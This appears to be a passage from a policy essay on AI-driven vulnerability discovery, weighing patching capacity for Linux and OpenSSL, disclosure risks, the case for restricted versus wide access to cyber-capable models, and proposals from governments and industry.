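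For Linux, OpenAI's own figures contradict the claim. When OpenAI finished its analysis after 10 days, the main version of the kernel had fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and people were publicly discussing 299. In some reports, "patched" seems to mean that OpenAI's agents had written a fix, which is only a proposal until a maintainer accepts it. The number of fixes in the kernel has presumably grown since. On 8 November, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote of the kernel as a whole that fixes were "now coming in faster than the new reports, and that sounds lovely if true".

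Of the 948 flaws, 61 were patched and 299 were under public discussion, which leaves exactly the 588 that Business Today reports as previously unknown. Other people had therefore found 360 of the flaws, or 38%, by the time OpenAI finished. That is encouraging, since many defenders are evidently searching the kernel. But it also supports VulnCheck's warning about unreported flaws, because if other researchers found more than a third of the 948, attackers could have found some too.

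### From a patch to a protected machine

Suppose attackers get a comparable model five months after OpenAI's search. The maintainers had already patched 61 of the 948 flaws, so they would have to fix about 177 a month to finish by then. But the fixes also have to reach users. If a hospital takes two months to install an update, the maintainers have only three months and would have to fix nearly 300 a month.

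Linux maintainers already fix a very large number of flaws. The Linux 7.2 release fixed more than 1,500 CVEs (flaws listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), up from about 500 in many earlier releases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. Releases come out every nine or ten weeks, so that is roughly 700 fixes a month. Maintainers would need to fix OpenAI's findings at about a quarter of that rate. This is a heavy load but probably not an impossible one, especially as each finding comes with a proposed patch.

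People remain the limiting factor. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, estimated that a third to a half of the 648 patches in one recent batch were low-priority fixes and clean-ups prompted by AI. "We are completely overwhelmed," he wrote. In May, Torvalds had called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Kernel developers have since started using frontier models to check patches and filter out bad reports. They have also deleted old code that hardly anyone uses, which removes its flaws without a patch.

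Smaller projects have less room to adapt. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports it received in a year, 43 led to a published CVE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. An engineer had to read the others too, and showing that a flaw can't be exploited is often harder than confirming that it can.

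Reports are much more useful when someone checks them first. ENISA used an OpenAI model to examine a European Union tool for tracking vulnerabilities and found four flaws, all of which the developers have fixed. The worst could have let an attacker take over an account by reusing an old password-recovery link. In a review of 27 projects, ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, confirmed 95% of the 88 issues they assessed. OpenSSL's figure of roughly one in ten isn't directly comparable, because an issue can be real without receiving a CVE. But a gap that large suggests that giving skilled reviewers access helps maintainers more than large numbers of unchecked reports from the public.

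OpenAI tries to limit the burden through Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits in which engineers review findings before maintainers see them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that "discovery alone does not protect users". The company sent the most serious Linux findings first, at the kernel community's suggestion, and is sending the rest gradually. The gradual pace is easier on maintainers, but some users will wait longer for a fix.

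Secrecy may not last until a flaw is patched. In spring 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported a serious Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, and those involved agreed to keep it private until 12 May. On 7 May, a developer who didn't know about the agreement published related work, so Kim had to disclose the flaw before full patches were ready. The developer had spotted the weakness in a public code change, without using AI, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. Linux Magazine's *Working Exploit for a Linux Kernel Flaw Made Public* describes another case, in which a working exploit was public before the kernel had a fix.

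Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, was tempted to assume that other people could easily find any flaw found with AI, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. If he is right, maintainers will more often have to publish these flaws before a patch is ready. Users could then at least switch off the affected feature, but attackers would also learn where to look.

Some machines will never be patched. A hospital scanner, for example, may run an old version of Linux that its manufacturer no longer updates, and the hospital can't replace the kernel on its own. Each flaw that defenders find and publish makes such a machine easier to attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software*, Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, acknowledged that finding more vulnerabilities "may harm some", such as organisations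 without several layers of defence. He expects suppliers to use AI to remove flaws from their products over time. That would make new scanners safer but wouldn't help a hospital that still uses an old one.

### The case for wide access with monitoring

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thinks restriction makes people less safe. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that developers should make their best closed models widely available, watch for abuse and respond to it quickly. He gives several reasons to think that defenders would gain more than attackers:

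- Defenders greatly outnumber attackers and have far more computing power.
- They control the software, so they can check it with AI before they release it.
- They are already losing, so they have a strong reason to adopt new tools. A skilled and well-funded team can break into almost any organisation with traditional methods and has less to gain.
- Attackers will mostly avoid closed models, where a dedicated team is watching them, and use open-weight models instead.

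If the last point is right, withholding a closed model does little to stop criminals and mainly deprives defenders. Some researchers similarly argue that the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower access tier, leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails.

The 2025 spying campaign counts partly against Saxe, since a capable group chose a closed service and got into several organisations before Anthropic stopped it. It also partly supports him, because Anthropic noticed the campaign and ended it, which no developer could have done with an open-weight model. A group that plans to attack once and then abandon the account has little reason to fear a ban, so monitoring deters it only if the developer reacts before the damage is done.

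Saxe's argument about numbers is also weak. Defenders as a whole have more computing power, but the hospital's three IT staff can't use it. Even if they are keen to adopt AI, they may have nobody who can test a patch on a machine that patients depend on. Large banks and small hospitals face the same attackers, who can choose the weaker target.

His argument is stronger for software that nobody has released yet. If the file server's maker uses a strong model to check each new version, it can fix a flaw before any hospital installs that version, so nobody needs a patch. Only defenders have this advantage. It is also a good reason to give access to ordinary software companies as well as security specialists, because those companies write most of the code.

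Saxe would rather have security experts spend their time on familiar weaknesses, such as administrator pages open to the internet, accounts without multi-factor authentication and networks where one stolen password gives access to everything. Fixing these would stop many attacks, whatever model the attacker used. Defenders can do this without access to a restricted model, so people on both sides of the dispute can support it.

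In July, Saxe pointed out that the crisis supporters of restriction feared had not arrived, and that AI had mostly improved existing tactics. But he wrote this before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before OpenAI released Astra. The lack of a crisis with weaker models is only modest evidence about stronger ones, especially since the developers had restricted access to the strongest model of the time.

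He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. Otherwise, he fears, much of the democratic world will run Chinese models with permission to execute commands on important servers. That concern is serious, but it is separate from whether vetted access helps defenders. A company that loosens access to a closed model can tighten it again if the results are bad, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

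### One flaw against many

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, so defenders have to deal with all of them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a certain model can find and exploit, and an attacker's search has a 50% chance of finding each one that remains. After defenders fix 95, the attacker still has a 97% chance of finding at least one of the other five, so nearly all the benefit comes from the last five fixes. That chance falls to 50% after 99 fixes and to zero after 100.

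Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe developed a more general version of this idea in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They argued that when both sides put more effort into finding flaws, attackers may gain at first, but defenders gain later, once they can find almost every flaw that an attacker could. On this view, better models could favour attackers for the next few years and defenders after that. Giving defenders a head start could shorten the period when attackers have the advantage.

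The calculation is too pessimistic for a well-designed system, where an attacker needs more than one flaw. Suppose an attack needs a flaw in each of three separate layers, such as the file server, the Linux kernel and the software that isolates one machine from another. If one flaw remains in each layer, and each has the same 50% chance of discovery, the attack succeeds only 12.5% of the time. OpenAI recommends this kind of isolation alongside updates. Extra layers also protect users against flaws that nobody has found yet, which patches can't do.

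Restricting access to a model should help most where defenders can find nearly all the flaws a given model could detect, and can deliver the fixes quickly. Firefox comes fairly close, because one organisation controls the code and most copies update themselves. Linux is harder, because its fixes have to pass through many companies before they reach a phone or a server. An unsupported hospital scanner gets no benefit, because it no longer receives fixes.

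On present evidence, a head start of a few months for the people who maintain widely used software seems worthwhile. The case for making other competent defenders wait is much weaker, because they can't fix anything during the delay while attackers get closer to having a comparable model.

### What governments could add

A company that controls who uses its model still can't make anyone install a patch. In October 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for governments that describes the present as "a defender's window", a short period when AI can give defenders an advantage. In it, OpenAI calls on governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: model developers, companies that host models, companies that build services on them, and users. It also calls for giving defenders advanced AI and for spending on neglected problems such as weak access controls and poorly funded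 software maintenance.

The duty on hosting companies could partly fill a gap left by restricting access. Many people who use open-weight models rent computers to run them, and a host could watch for obvious attacks that the model's developer can't see. But the duty wouldn't cover criminals who have suitable hardware or hosts in countries without such rules. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the blueprint, because it sells the tools it wants governments to give defenders.

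The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, puts more emphasis on speed. Its paper *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls on every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. It also recommends that the US government act as a clearing house that sets priorities for fixing vulnerabilities. In July the government announced a similar programme, Gold Eagle, to receive reports of flaws and coordinate patches. A clearing house could save maintainers from reading reports of the same flaw from several researchers. But it would also hold a list of unpatched flaws in one place, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

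Industry has made similar promises. More than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, signed a letter setting out tasks for AI developers, security firms and governments, according to Business Standard's *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different*. At least five coalitions to speed up open-source fixes also appeared within about two months in 2026. It is too early to tell whether these coalitions will bring in more engineers or mainly hold meetings.

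The European Union relies more on legal duties for manufacturers, whose products must have security built in under its Cyber Resilience Act. Hans de Vries, ENISA's chief cybersecurity and operational officer, argued in May that with AI scanning available, companies could no longer claim not to know about flaws in their products. That argument assumes that companies have good scanning tools, so a strict legal duty fits badly with a model that only selected firms can use. The law's main obligations don't apply until 11 December 2027. If the NCSC's forecast is right, attackers will probably have an open-weight model as good as Astra before then.

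European agencies need American permission to access the strongest models, even where they have agreements with OpenAI. By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra but did not yet have the newest version of Mythos. Vincent Strubel, who heads France's cybersecurity agency, has pointed out that France's certification scheme for cloud services can reduce some risks of dependence but can't guarantee access if a foreign government blocks exports. The United States blocked exports of Anthropic's models in June.
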